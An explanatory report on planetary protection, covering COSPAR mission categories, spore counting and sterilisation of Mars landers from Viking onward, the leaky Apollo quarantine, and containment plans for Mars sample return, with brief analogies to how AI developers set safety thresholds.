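The new threshold is −28 °C, which is 10 degrees below the coldest temperature at which anyone has recorded an Earth organism multiplying, to leave a safety margin (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024, *Planetary Protection of Icy Worlds*). Planners can also estimate how temperature rises with depth in an ice shell more easily than they can locate every pocket of brine.

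The temperature test is also cautious because a place that is warm enough still counts even if it is too dry or salty for life. It is less cautious about heat from the spacecraft. If a crash briefly melts some ice, planners can ignore the meltwater unless it opens a path to warmer places below. The threshold would have to change if biologists found an organism that grew below −28 °C, but its margin allows for the discovery of one that grows at slightly lower temperatures than those already known.

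### Curiosity's late change of class

When one class has stricter requirements than another, people have a reason to argue that their own case belongs in the less strict one. That argument is especially hard to resist when the work is nearly finished. The same is true of the capability thresholds at which AI developers promise stronger safeguards.

When NASA first proposed the Curiosity rover in 2004, it put the rover in a class equivalent to IVc, which would have let it explore places with ice or water. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If the Mars rover finds water, it could be H2 ... uh oh!* (2012), engineers had to sterilise every part that would touch the ground, including the drill bits and all six wheels. The three bits were supposed to travel in a sterile box that would stay closed until the rover reached Mars.

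About six months before Curiosity's launch, engineers opened the box of drill bits and fitted one to the drill. They feared that a rough landing might damage the drill's loading mechanism, and they wanted the rover to be able to drill at least some holes if it did. They also tested all the bits for organic contamination, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*. They worked in very clean conditions but did not consult Cassie Conley, the planetary protection officer, beforehand.

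Conley found out too late to restore the original plan. On 1 November 2011, 25 days before launch, she had NASA move the mission to a class, effectively IVa, that allowed it to touch the surface only where there was no ice or water. She later said on Science Friday (*Mars Rover May Be Contaminated with Earth Microbes*, 2012) that the rover had violated no planetary protection requirements, because its landing site near the equator required the spacecraft to be clean but not sterile.

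The new class suited the site, where scientists expected no ice within reach of the drill. NASA also had a reasonable argument for fitting the bit, since a broken loading mechanism could have left a $2.5 billion mission unable to drill at all. Conley thought the result was acceptable but said the engineers should have asked first. If they had, she could have refused with little disruption. By November, insisting on the original class would probably have delayed the launch, and the next good opportunity to fly to Mars was about two years away.

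The change also made protecting Mars depend more on knowing where the water was. A sterile drill would have been safe even if the scientists were wrong about the site. Because the bits were no longer sterile, the rover would have to avoid any ice it found, at least until experts had reviewed the risk. Conley said the rover might study the ice from a distance with its laser.

### Borderline worlds

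COSPAR puts a mission in Category II if there is only a "remote" chance of harmful contamination and in a stricter category if the chance is "significant". "Remote" means that the target has no places where Earth organisms could multiply, or that the organisms are very unlikely to reach them. "Significant" means that such places exist and that there is "some likelihood" of organisms reaching them by a plausible route. COSPAR gives no general numerical threshold between "very unlikely" and "some likelihood", so two careful committees could classify the same mission differently.

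A single measured quantity can settle a borderline case, as it did for Venus. The planet's surface is far too hot for life, but parts of its clouds are mild. Coustenis and colleagues report that a COSPAR subcommittee kept Venus in Category II because measurements put the water activity in the clouds below 0.6, the lowest level at which microbes are known to grow on Earth. The subcommittee would reconsider if new measurements showed a higher value.

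The dwarf planet Ceres is a borderline case. Parts of its surface may not be mostly ice, and the water there may be too salty for life. COSPAR still counts it as an icy world, partly because it may be active and has signs of liquid at depth. Wrongly including Ceres would lead to some unnecessary analysis, but wrongly leaving it out could let a lander carrying microbes from Earth reach the liquid.

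### When discoveries change the categories

In 1981 Barengoltz and colleagues thought only Titan, among the outer planets' moons, was of particular biological interest, so they placed Galileo, a planned Jupiter orbiter, in Category II, with no cleaning required for planetary protection. After arriving in 1995, Galileo found strong evidence of an ocean beneath Europa's ice. NASA could no longer clean the spacecraft, so in 2003 it steered Galileo into Jupiter to make sure it never hit Europa. This worked because controllers could still steer the spacecraft, but they would have had no comparable remedy for a lander already in the ice.

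The National Research Council committee that applied the Coleman-Sagan method to Europa in 2000 could not agree on how to extend the categories to missions there, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System* (2012).

The Moon's classification has been both loosened and tightened. The Apollo samples suggested that the Moon was too dry even for the chemistry that precedes life, so it went into Category I. In the early 2000s, robotic missions led scientists to suspect that permanently shadowed craters near the poles held ice with a layered record of the solar system's history. COSPAR moved the Moon to Category II in 2008 and asked every lander's team for a full list of the organic materials on board.

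By 2021 many more agencies and companies were planning to land on the Moon. After a National Academies study and a survey of scientists, COSPAR relaxed its rule that missions list the organic materials they carry. Missions to most of the surface, now Category IIa, only have to report what their engines release, because the gases can drift across the Moon and freeze in the shadowed craters. Missions to those craters and the areas around the poles, now Category IIb, must still provide the full list.

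Relaxing this rule carried little risk because Earth microbes cannot grow on the Moon, and neither the old rule nor the new one barred landings at any site. The lists help later scientists recognise material from Earth, but they do not keep it out of the ice. Relaxing the rules for a place where microbes could multiply would need much stronger evidence.

Regular reviews can keep categories from falling too far behind the science. Gizmodo reported that an independent board advising NASA recommended re-evaluating planetary protection twice a decade and changing how the agency classifies its targets. COSPAR (2024) allows missions to tailor their precautions if they still meet the policy's objectives. Teams can then use new evidence before COSPAR rewrites a category, but this brings back some of the case-by-case negotiation that the categories were supposed to end.

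## Turning the limit into something that can be measured

An inspector cannot tell from examining a finished lander whether its chance of contaminating Mars is one in 10,000. The rules for Mars landers therefore limit the bioburden, the number of living microbes aboard, and engineers estimate it by counting spores. A spore is a dormant form that some bacteria take when conditions become harsh. It can survive drying, radiation, cleaning chemicals and heat that would kill the same bacterium while it was growing. According to COSPAR, planners chose spores for this hardiness early in the Viking programme.

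### How engineers count spores

For COSPAR's purposes, a "spore" is any microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80 °C and then grows in air, on a standard nutrient jelly, within three days. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich (2026), in *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook*, describe how the European Space Agency (ESA) runs the test, which microbiologists call an assay:

1. A technician wets a sterile swab and rubs it over a patch of up to 25 square centimetres three times, in a different direction each time. A colleague photographs and records the spot.
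2. The technician snaps the head of the swab off into a tube of sterile water and sends it to a laboratory, which must process it within 24 hours.
3. Laboratory staff shake the microbes loose, heat the tube to 80 °C for 15 minutes and cool it quickly. The heat kills most microbes that are not spores.
4. They spread the liquid on plates of nutrient jelly and keep the plates at 32 °C for 72 hours.
5. They count the colonies and work back to the number of spores on the surface.

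Technicians use wipes instead of swabs on large surfaces. They also process swabs that have touched nothing, to check that the microbes did not come from the laboratory.

ESA assumes that a swab picks up 45% of the spores it passes over, and the laboratory puts 80% of the liquid on plates. Each colony therefore represents 1 / (0.45 × 0.8), or about 2.8 spores. One colony from a patch of 25 square centimetres corresponds to about 1,100 spores per square metre. If a surface had 300 spores per square metre, scattered at random, about three-quarters of the swabs would grow nothing. A single swab gives little information, so engineers average many. On one set of insulation, they sampled 6.5 of 26 square metres and estimated 74 spores per square metre, or about 1,900 in total.

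### The limits for a Mars lander

| What the limit covers | Spores allowed |
|---|---|
| Average on exposed surfaces, inside and out | 300 per square metre |
| All exposed surfaces together | 300,000 |
| The whole lander, including joints and the inside of solid materials | 500,000 |
| Surfaces of a lander that looks for life or enters a Special Region | 30, or the same degree of sterility for the parts that matter |

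A lander with 1,000 square metres of surface reaches the first two limits together. A larger lander has to be cleaner, so one with 1,500 square metres could carry an average of only 200 spores per square metre.

Engineers can't swab the inside of a block of plastic, so where they have no better information, ESA has them assume 130 spores per cubic centimetre of non-metallic material. At that rate, a litre and a half would add 195,000 spores, nearly all of the difference between 300,000 and 500,000, unless they could show that heat during manufacture had killed some of them. Much of a lander's official total can therefore be assumed rather than measured.

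Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich trace the surface limits to more than 2,000 assays of the two Viking landers, taken before NASA sterilised them. The limits reflect how clean engineers could get a lander in the 1970s by careful assembly and wiping. ESA assumes this is clean enough to keep the chance of harmful contamination to one in 1,000, but the assays could not show that.

### Why nobody counts the last 30 spores

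The limit of 30 is the ordinary surface limit of 300,000 divided by 10,000. COSPAR assumes that a team first meets the ordinary limit and then kills all but one in 10,000 of the microbes, usually with dry heat. The team uses the count it took before heating and the known effect of the treatment to prove compliance, and ESA does no assay afterwards.

The team would learn very little from a count. Thirty spores on 1,000 square metres is one for every 33 square metres, and a wipe picks up only about a fifth of the spores it passes over. Technicians would have to wipe about 170 square metres to collect one spore. They would also have to unseal the lander, which could let new microbes in.

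The answer therefore depends on how well engineers know the effect of heat. On dry, exposed surfaces at 125 °C, ESA assumes that each 30 minutes kills 90% of the remaining microbes, so a thousandfold reduction takes an hour and a half. ESA requires more than 35 hours for a 10,000-fold reduction, rather than the two hours this rate implies, because clean rooms contain a few spores that resist heat far better than the rest. For the same reason, a team cannot claim a millionfold reduction by doing a thousandfold treatment twice.

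### Baking the Viking landers

NASA considered sterilising the Viking landers with ethylene oxide, a gas that is toxic, corrosive and explosive when mixed with air. It chose heat because engineers could control it more closely. The choice affected almost every part of the design. Meltzer reports that tests covered more than 40,000 parts of 262 types. Some solder turned brittle, bolts worked loose as different metals expanded, and the engineers had to design a new tape recorder with metal tape.

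NASA applied the heat in two steps. Suppliers and the main contractor first baked individual components to kill microbes buried inside them. In June 1975, technicians at Kennedy Space Center sealed each assembled lander in a protective shell and put it in an oven. They also pumped hot nitrogen through the interior, because with outside heat alone the outer parts would have been heated for far too long before the middle was hot. The coldest contaminated point had to stay at 111.7 °C or above for 30 hours. Including warming and cooling, the process took over 43 hours for one lander and almost 50 for the other.

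Wolfson (1977), in *Post Viking Planetary Protection Requirements Study*, recalls that the hardware engineers wanted no extra heat, while those responsible for quarantine worried that there would be too little. The project took about 500 temperature measurements on a model of the lander to find the coldest points.

The National Research Council says that the Viking project credited the heat treatment with a 10,000-fold reduction, based on how a common laboratory bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, survives heat. ESA's current tables would require about 53 hours at 111.7 °C for the same credit on exposed surfaces. By those tables, Viking's 30 hours would count as only a thousandfold reduction, so the official estimate of surviving spores would rise from 30 to 300 without anyone finding more microbes. The landers did not necessarily carry that many, because their parts had already been heated once.

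Heat also limited the science the mission could do. One lander's instrument for analysing organic compounds developed a leak during the final bake. NASA didn't repair it, because that would have meant opening the shell, sterilising the lander again and perhaps missing the launch window. According to a history of the programme at Solar Views, repeating the sterilisation would have taken about five days. The leak ruled out a few of the most sensitive measurements, most of which the other lander could make. Designers also left glucose out of the life-detection experiments because it would have broken down in the heat, and dropped an experiment that needed an enzyme.

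Viking cost $1.06 billion, including $610 million to develop the landers, according to The Planetary Society's *The Cost of NASA's Viking missions*. If planetary protection accounted for more than a tenth of the total, as Fairén argues, it cost more than $100 million at 1970s prices. It is hard to say how much of that NASA would have saved under looser rules. Wolfson reports that the project decided to sterilise the landers even if the official estimate of the chance of Earth microbes growing on Mars fell a thousandfold, because the microbes could have ruined the search for life. Meltzer adds that using parts that could survive heat sterilisation made the landers more reliable, though nobody built an unheated lander for comparison.

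### What the count leaves out

Most microbes never grow on the plates. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich cite an estimate that the standard test detects less than 0.1% of the organisms on a spacecraft. On that estimate, a lander with 300,000 counted spores carries more than 300 million organisms. Many of them are probably more fragile than spores and would die on the way, but a contamination model based only on the spore count could leave out some that would survive.

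The test conditions are also a poor match for Mars. The plates favour microbes that thrive on rich food, oxygen and warmth, whereas Mars has very little oxygen and is usually far below freezing. A microbe that grew slowly in the cold without oxygen would be more worrying there, but it would not appear in the count. ESA sometimes runs extra cultures for fungi and for microbes that live without oxygen or on little food, but it uses the results for research, not to decide whether a mission complies.

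Cleaning changes which microbes are left as well as how many. Clean rooms are dry and staff regularly wash them with harsh chemicals, so the survivors tend to be hardy. ESA advises staff to alternate disinfectants so that microbes don't adapt to any one of them. If a treatment removes 90% of the microbes on a lander but leaves the 10% best able to survive the flight, the risk falls by less than 90%.

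People can also focus on meeting a fixed number instead of thinking about harm, as can happen when AI developers treat a test score as proof that a model is safe. Within the ordinary limits, a spore on a wheel counts the same as one on an antenna that will never touch the ground, so a team can lower its total by cleaning whatever is easiest to reach. Fairén and colleagues complain more broadly that a mission can meet its limits in full and still leave the most promising places unexplored. Even Rosalind Franklin, ESA's life-seeking rover, will stay out of Special Regions.

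### Why agencies still use it

Despite these faults, two laboratories can run the test on the same surface and expect similar answers. ESA specifies the type of swab, the temperatures and the calculation. It audits each laboratory, watches the staff work and normally renews their certificates every year. Nobody could audit an estimate of growth on Mars in this way. A project manager short of time will also find it hard to dispute a count of colonies on a plate.

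Engineers also get the results while they can still act on them. Viking's teams took about 250 samples at each of several stages of assembly, so they could find a dirty area and clean it before building over it. A probability calculated at the end of the project would not have shown them which areas to clean.

Spores are a sensible test of whether cleaning has worked, because a treatment that kills them will kill most other microbes too. They are a much weaker guide to what the surviving microbes would do on Mars. Agencies could keep the spore limit as an enforceable minimum requirement and use other evidence to decide whether the limit is low enough.

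### What genetic methods could add

Some of that evidence could come from DNA. ESA has collected microbes from its clean rooms since 2003 and began sequencing one marker gene from them in 2016. Sequencing this gene identifies many organisms that will not grow on a culture plate, but it misses some groups and often cannot distinguish close relatives that differ in hardiness.

ESA is introducing metagenomics, which sequences the DNA of all the organisms in a sample together. Researchers can then look for genes that help microbes withstand radiation, salt, cold or drying. If nothing in a clean room could survive the journey, ESA might be able to sterilise less. If the room contained something unusually tough, engineers could choose a treatment that killed it.

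Sequencing has its own weaknesses. It can pick up DNA from dead cells, and a microbe with a gene that helps it survive harsh conditions may still die on Mars. Technicians must also bake the wipes at 170 °C for 24 hours before sampling to remove stray DNA. Agencies would also have to decide what result should stop a launch, because nobody has agreed how many radiation-resistance genes are too many, as they have for spores. In July 2026, European missions could still certify their bioburden only with the spore assay, though ESA planned to add DNA-based methods to its requirements over the next few years.

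### What protection costs

Sinibaldi (2026), in *Testing the hypothesis*, used records and interviews from ESA missions to check the common belief that planetary protection is expensive.

| Mission | Estimated share of mission cost | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| JUICE, an orbiter to Jupiter's icy moons | Well below 1% | Eight months of extra work on calculations |
| Rosalind Franklin, a Mars rover | Up to about 5% | About 12,200 assays, nine engineers and five laboratory technicians |
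| Beagle 2, a Mars lander launched in 2003 | Perhaps 10–15% for facilities | Europe's first very clean building for assembling a Mars lander |

More than half of the cost for landers went on facilities and new methods. Later missions should pay less if they can reuse them, but reuse is not always possible. Beagle 2's clean room, for example, was too small for the next rover, so it went out of service. New genetic methods will require more investment.

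The percentages are believable but hard to check. ESA's contracts prevented Sinibaldi from publishing the actual sums, and records for the older missions were difficult to find. Sinibaldi also works on planetary protection at ESA and uses the study to help argue that planetary protection is valuable. The percentages also depend on how the study divided shared costs. JUICE needed most of its protective measures anyway to survive radiation, and a rover looking for traces of life would need clean instruments even without the rules.

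The estimates are less informative about the risk of delay. The team behind the United Arab Emirates' Mars orbiter chose to prove that the spacecraft was unlikely to hit the planet, rather than to control its bioburden. According to *The Emirates Mars Mission*, the mission's leaders thought a bioburden programme would put the spacecraft's development at greater risk.

The study also does not settle the dispute between Fairén's group and NASA's planetary protection officers over the cost of reaching Special Regions. *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures* explains that only the parts of Rosalind Franklin that touch samples must be sterile, so the 5% does not include baking a whole spacecraft. Fairén and colleagues quote a study of sample-return missions which reported that most designers thought baking a whole spacecraft with modern electronics would be "extraordinarily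 expensive". A rover that landed on dry ground and sterilised only the parts that entered a Special Region should cost less, but ESA's figures do not show how much less.

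## How quarantine worked and failed in the Apollo programme

Cleaning a spacecraft protects its destination, but protecting Earth requires containing whatever comes back. NASA is the only agency that has tried this with people. It isolated the crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 and exposed mice, quail and seedlings to the material they brought back, and nobody found anything dangerous. The quarantine leaked repeatedly, as some of the people responsible for it had expected.

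### The plan

NASA first wanted a special laboratory to protect the lunar rocks. In February 1964, engineers in Houston proposed a single clean room about three metres square (Carter, 2001, *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*). That July, a conference of biologists and health officials urged NASA to isolate the astronauts for at least three weeks, along with their spacecraft and samples. By October 1965, the clean room had become a building of 8,000 square metres, the Lunar Receiving Laboratory.

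The designers of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory had to keep the rocks clean and also contain any germs on them. Keeping rocks clean requires higher air pressure around them than outside, so that any leak blows dirt away, whereas containing germs requires lower pressure. The biologists' demand for containment took priority, so air leaked inwards. Staff handled many of the rocks in a vacuum chamber, using gloves that had to withstand full atmospheric pressure. According to Meltzer, the gloves were so stiff that it was hard to use small tools.

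The US Public Health Service told NASA in 1965 that it would refuse to let the astronauts into the country if NASA handled them like earlier crews. The following year NASA set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which brought together the health service, the agriculture and interior departments, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA itself. David Sencer, head of what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, chaired it. The plan that emerged had five stages:

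1. On the way home, the crew would vacuum up lunar dust and run the cabin air through filters.
2. After splashdown, they would put on isolation garments, suits with respirators that filtered the air they breathed out.
3. A helicopter would take them to an aircraft carrier, where they would enter the mobile quarantine facility, a converted Airstream trailer that could isolate six people for ten days.
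4. The trailer would travel to Houston by ship, aircraft and truck, and the crew would stay in the laboratory until 21 days after their first exposure to lunar material.
5. Meanwhile, staff would try to grow microbes from the samples and would expose animals and plants to them, including germ-free mice, shrimp, oysters, cockroaches and algae.

The crew could leave after 21 days if everyone stayed healthy. Doctors would extend the quarantine for an illness they could not explain, but not for one they could trace to Earth. Three weeks is long enough for many infections from Earth to cause symptoms, but nobody knew how long a lunar infection might take. The samples would stay in quarantine for at least 30 days.

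Geologists objected to losing so much rock to these tests. They wanted to limit the share to 5%, while NASA's medical staff asked for 10%. Walter Kemmerer, the doctor who planned the quarantine, calculated that 1.2 kg would make the tests 99.9% reliable, but to do so he had to assume how many microbes each gram contained. The two sides were still arguing three months before launch.

### A late laboratory and a fixed date

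President Kennedy had committed the United States to landing on the Moon before 1970. George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed flights, admitted to Congress in 1966 that the agency should have seen the need for the laboratory in 1961 instead of 1964. Congress released the money late, contractors finished the building in September 1967, and much of the equipment arrived behind schedule. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme, reports that in September 1968 the official in charge of lunar receiving warned that only 300 days remained, and that weekends and briefings would use up more than a third of them. NASA now says it is planning for Mars samples from the start.

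The laboratory's manager, Persa Bell, considered quarantine a waste of time and money. Bell and Kemmerer soon stopped speaking to each other almost entirely.

Rehearsals went badly. Gloves failed repeatedly in October 1968, and inspectors then listed 72 required changes and 91 desirable ones. In a month-long rehearsal in March 1969, every laboratory had at least one break in containment. On 7 April, Sencer wrote to NASA's Administrator that the regulators could not certify the building without drastic changes, and listed 22 things to fix.

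A team inspected the laboratory in late May, but according to Carter nobody checked afterwards that NASA had made the changes the team asked for. Instead, the person in charge of each test area signed a certificate of readiness. The last signature came less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down, so it could not have influenced the decision to launch.

John Hodge, who had led the earlier inspection, suggested testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, an illness that disables people for several days. NASA's managers objected, and the committee advised against using a dangerous microbe because a leak could have made much of Houston ill. Harmless microbes, which the 1964 conference had recommended for trial runs, would have been a safer way to find leaks.

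### The dispute over the hatch

The Public Health Service wanted the Navy to lift the capsule onto the ship unopened. NASA's engineers replied that the capsule was too heavy to lift safely with the crew inside, and that the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when an earlier one sank. Some committee members then asked for filters on the vents that let air in and out after splashdown. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of flight crews, said that with filters the cabin would become dangerously hot and full of carbon dioxide within about 12 minutes. The committee gave up the filters in return for the isolation garments and more careful cleaning during the flight.

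Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences, thought that opening and venting the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless, but he recognised that the committee could not stop the programme. Under an agreement of August 1967, the regulators had promised to do nothing that might affect the lunar missions unless every agency on the committee recommended it, which gave NASA a veto because it had a seat. NASA had to consult the committee before compromising containment, except when it thought the safety of the mission required doing so. In July 1969 the regulators chose a NASA employee, the head of medical operations in Houston, as their agent for imposing quarantine during the flight.

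Sencer still had some influence, because NASA would have found it embarrassing to fly without the regulators' approval. His letters of April 1969 made NASA put an experienced engineer in charge of getting the laboratory certified. But after protesting for the record about recovery at sea, he accepted the "theoretical risk" for the first mission, provided the crew followed strict cleaning procedures. According to Carter, he gave way because he did not want to be remembered as the man who kept America from reaching the Moon on time.

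### Apollo 11 from splashdown to release

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969. When they took off their helmets back in the lander, they breathed in lunar dust, which Armstrong thought smelled of wet gunpowder. Before rejoining Michael Collins in the capsule, they cleaned up what dust they could. They also kept the pressure in the capsule higher than in the lander, so that air would not carry dust into the capsule.

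The capsule vented air as it came down in the Pacific on 24 July. Swimmers passed isolation garments through the hatch, sprayed disinfectant around the hatch and vents, and helped the crew into a raft. The respirators had filters that stopped 99.98% of very small particles. But the astronauts later found salt water inside the garments, so unfiltered air could probably have leaked out.

On the carrier, President Nixon congratulated the crew through the trailer's window, while a helicopter stood by to take him away if the trailer leaked. The first rocks and film reached Houston the next day, and scientists opened the first box about 48 hours after splashdown, according to NASA. One of the film magazines had fallen onto the Moon's surface. A technician who picked it up in Houston found black dust on his hand, and he and the five colleagues in the room with him had to wash, shower and go into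 quarantine.

The crew arrived on 27 July. Over the next two weeks a pair of gloves burst, exposing two technicians, and a leaking vacuum line exposed four more. Time's *Space*, a report published that August, counted ten contamination alarms in nearly three weeks, most of them false, and 23 people in the quarantine quarters. Carter mentions only two breaks in containment, which put six workers in quarantine, while a more recent archival study counts 24 exposed workers.

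These accidents were less serious than the opening of the capsule. When a glove burst, staff could isolate the wearer, so a second barrier remained as long as someone noticed the leak. Once the capsule was open at sea, disinfectant was the only barrier between its contents and the ocean.

The committee agreed to release the crew on 11 August, and NASA began sending samples to outside scientists on 12 September.

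### What officials expected

The historian Dagomar Degroot published the archival study in the journal *Isis* in June 2023. According to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, Degroot found that the scientists at the 1964 conference thought quarantine was necessary but would probably fail. At best, they hoped to delay an escape until researchers had found a countermeasure. NASA officials also knew that the quarantine probably would not stop a dangerous microbe, but they assured the public that they could protect the planet. In 1966 NASA's deputy administrator told Congress that even though the probability was very low, "we, of course, must not take any risks".

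Degroot also found that the laboratory's emergency plans involved breaking isolation during a fire or medical emergency. A severe lunar infection would have been a medical emergency, so the quarantine could have failed in the case it was designed for.

IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon, the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* quotes Degroot's conclusion that the kinds of microbe most likely to have evolved on the Moon would "in all probability" have infected the astronauts and escaped into the Pacific and from the laboratory. Escape into the ocean seems likely, given the open hatch, but it is less certain that the microbes would have survived there, since organisms adapted to a dry vacuum might have died in seawater. Degroot says that NASA largely hid the breaches from the public, although *Time* reported some of them within days.

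Degroot argues that officials put likely, limited dangers ahead of an unlikely catastrophe, and that people do the same with nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial intelligence. The choice about the hatch fits this description, since it put the familiar danger of drowning, faced by three men the recovery engineers knew by name, ahead of a hypothetical lunar plague that would have threatened everyone.

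### The case for accepting the risk

NASA had good reasons to think the danger was small. The Moon's surface has no air or liquid water and is exposed to intense ultraviolet light. Few scientists expected to find life there, and the first crews would take samples from only about 10 to 15 centimetres down. James Goddard, Sencer's predecessor, replied in 1965 that microbes might survive in sheltered places, and nobody at the meeting could refute this. It was still reasonable for officials to match their precautions to a risk they considered tiny. Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations, went further and called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, however, suggests that even a tiny chance of harmful life might have justified careful measures.

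Mueller told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in 100 million, and soon afterwards one in a billion. Neither figure had a firmer basis than the early growth estimates for Mars, but they can be used to test the decision about the hatch. If a lunar microbe would have killed all of the roughly 3.5 billion people then alive, a one in 100 million chance comes to 35 expected deaths, and a one in a billion chance to 3.5. If lifting the sealed capsule had added a 1% risk of killing three astronauts, it would have added only 0.03 expected deaths.

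On either figure, lifting the capsule unopened looks better if it would have removed most of the danger. But a microbe kept out of the ocean could still have escaped from the laboratory. If lifting the capsule unopened would have removed only 1% of the danger, the two risks would have been about equal at one in a billion. Slayton's decision is therefore easier to defend if the laboratory was poor at containing microbes.

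This defence does not cover what NASA told the public. Officials could have said they considered the risk low enough to accept an imperfect quarantine.

### How the quarantine ended

NASA relaxed the rules as evidence came in. The committee no longer required isolation garments for Apollo 12, so the crew wore ordinary flight suits and respirators on the way to the trailer. After Apollo 14, in 1971, NASA stopped quarantining crews, though it continued biological tests on samples from the remaining missions. The National Academies explain that studies of lunar material found no threat to health or the environment, so missions returning it no longer count as restricted Earth returns.

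This was a sensible way to loosen a precaution, but it could not help the first crew, because the evidence that quarantine was unnecessary came from material that Apollo 11 had already brought to Earth.

### What the harmless outcome proves

Astronauts breathed the lunar dust and technicians got it on their skin, and none of them caught a lunar disease. This is good evidence that the samples were harmless, but almost no evidence that the quarantine worked. If there was a one in 100 million chance that the samples contained something dangerous, a harmless outcome was certain with a perfect quarantine and still 99.999999% likely with no quarantine at all.

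The burst gloves and the salt water in the suits are better evidence about the quarantine, because they showed that barriers had failed even though nothing dangerous was behind them. The rehearsals had revealed similar faults before the flight, when there was still time to delay it.

Leaks can also make a positive result hard to interpret. The Apollo 12 crew brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon for more than two years, and scientists in Houston found living bacteria inside it. They concluded that a technician had breathed on the camera before launch and that the bacteria had survived on the Moon. But the bacteria could also have got in while staff examined the camera in the laboratory. They belonged to a common species from the human mouth and throat, so nobody mistook them for lunar life. Scientists would have found it much harder to rule out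 a lunar origin for an unfamiliar species.

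## Containing samples brought back from Mars

A robotic mission to Mars avoids the hardest choice Apollo faced because its capsule has no crew to rescue. Engineers can keep the capsule sealed all the way to a laboratory or, if they doubt the seals, keep it away from Earth. Agencies have set stricter rules for Mars samples than for lunar ones because Mars is more likely to harbor life. These rules remain untried because no mission has yet brought a sample back.

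### What the rules require

COSPAR classes a mission that brings samples back from Mars as a restricted Earth return. Under this category, the capsule must not break open when it lands, and the mission's team must sterilise or seal away all returning hardware that has touched Mars or picked up its dust. The samples must stay contained until scientists either sterilise them or test them for life and biological hazards and judge them safe.

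The rules also cover failures on the way home. If the team thinks the containment is damaged and the team cannot sterilise the sample, COSPAR says it should abandon the sample and not let the spacecraft return to Earth or the Moon. This is possible only while controllers can still steer the spacecraft away. COSPAR's earlier rules therefore required approval before launch from Earth, before departure from Mars and before the final commitment to re-entry.

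### From Mars to the laboratory

NASA and ESA produced a detailed design for returning rock, soil and air that the Perseverance rover has been sealing in tubes. In the version they were working on in 2023, the return had five steps:

1. A rocket carries the tubes from the surface into orbit around Mars inside a closed container.
2. A European orbiter catches the container, and lamps on board sterilise its outside with ultraviolet light.
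3. Machinery seals it inside a second, clean container and places that in an entry capsule. Engineers call this "breaking the chain of contact", because nothing exposed to Mars is left on the outside.
4. Controllers check by radio that the seals and lamps have worked. About three days before arrival, according to Sarli, the capsule separates and heads for Earth. The orbiter then steers away.
5. The capsule lands in the Utah desert without a parachute. A recovery team encloses it in more layers and takes it to a laboratory as secure as those that handle the most dangerous known viruses.

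NASA (2022) said it was designing the capsule to withstand forces well beyond those it expected at landing.

The ultraviolet step was new, since earlier advice had favoured heat. Nagaraja, Domagal-Goldman and colleagues reported in *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment* that up to 36 milligrams of wind-blown dust might stick to the container, and they worried that it could shade microbes from the light.

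Ansdell and Clement (2024), in *MSR Planetary Protection*, described tests of how ultraviolet light affects spores. A layer of imitation Martian dust 0.02 millimetres thick blocked about 90% of the most lethal ultraviolet light. Spores under it still died, but about ten times more slowly. Fewer than one in a billion wind-blown grains on Mars are as wide as that layer was thick. In another test, about eight minutes under lamps left no survivors among eight million unusually resistant spores.

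The lamp test used organisms from Earth and took place at room temperature and pressure, not in the cold vacuum of space. Nagaraja and colleagues accepted the assumption that Martian life would resemble life on Earth, but warned that ultraviolet light might not kill something built differently. They wanted a sensor to confirm that the lamps had worked and a backup plan in case they failed. A second container would still hold any organism that survived the light.

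### Where one in a million came from

ESA's rule limits the chance of releasing unsterilised Martian material to at most one in a million during the first 100 years after launch from Mars. Even a single particle counts as a release if it is at least 0.01 micrometres across.

The one-in-a-million figure comes from a 1999 letter by John Rummel, then NASA's planetary protection officer. He chose a limit on particles because engineers could design for it and verify it remotely, while a perfectly gas-tight seal would have been much harder to build and monitor. According to the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), Rummel's draft used a probability that governments and the public already widely accepted. The figure was also meant to be strict enough to show how much containment would cost.

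The foundation, an association of European research organisations, traced the figure to a 1973 notice in the US government's official journal, which treated a risk that small as "essentially zero". Regulators around the world then adopted it, apparently without much expert discussion, and applied it to different things. US food regulation uses it for a person's lifetime risk of cancer, and British safety guidance uses it for a yearly risk of death. Manufacturers of surgical equipment use it for the chance that an item still carries a living microbe, a choice American health officials call "strictly arbitrary". The foundation found almost no justification for the number but kept it because it had become the usual standard for excellent risk management.

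The particle size had a firmer scientific basis. In 1999 Rummel set it at 0.2 micrometres, the pore size of filters that laboratories used to sterilise liquids. By 2012 microbiologists had found living cells that could pass through such filters. The foundation's study group also decided to count particles that carry genes but cannot reproduce alone, such as viruses and gene transfer agents (virus-like particles that some microbes use to pass pieces of DNA to others).

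| Object | Diameter in micrometres |
|---|---|
| Smallest known virus | 0.017 |
| Gene transfer agents | 0.03–0.08 |
| Smallest microbes that depend on a host | 0.1–0.2 |
| *Pelagibacter ubique*, a free-living ocean bacterium | 0.12–0.2 |

The group set the basic limit at 0.01 micrometres, smaller than everything in the table. It would tolerate the release of a single particle between 0.01 and 0.05 micrometres if engineers could not do better at reasonable cost and independent experts agreed. It considered releasing anything larger unacceptable under any circumstances, because a larger particle might contain a whole organism. The group thought a Martian virus was very unlikely to do harm, since viruses are closely adapted to the hosts they depend on, but it could not show that the risk was zero.

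The limit applies to the chance of a release, not the chance of harm. A released particle would cause harm only if it contained something alive that could survive on Earth, multiply and spread, and then cause disease or displace other species. If the chance of that were one in 1,000, the overall risk of harm would be one in a billion. The study group refused to estimate the chance that a release would cause harm because nobody knows whether Mars has life.

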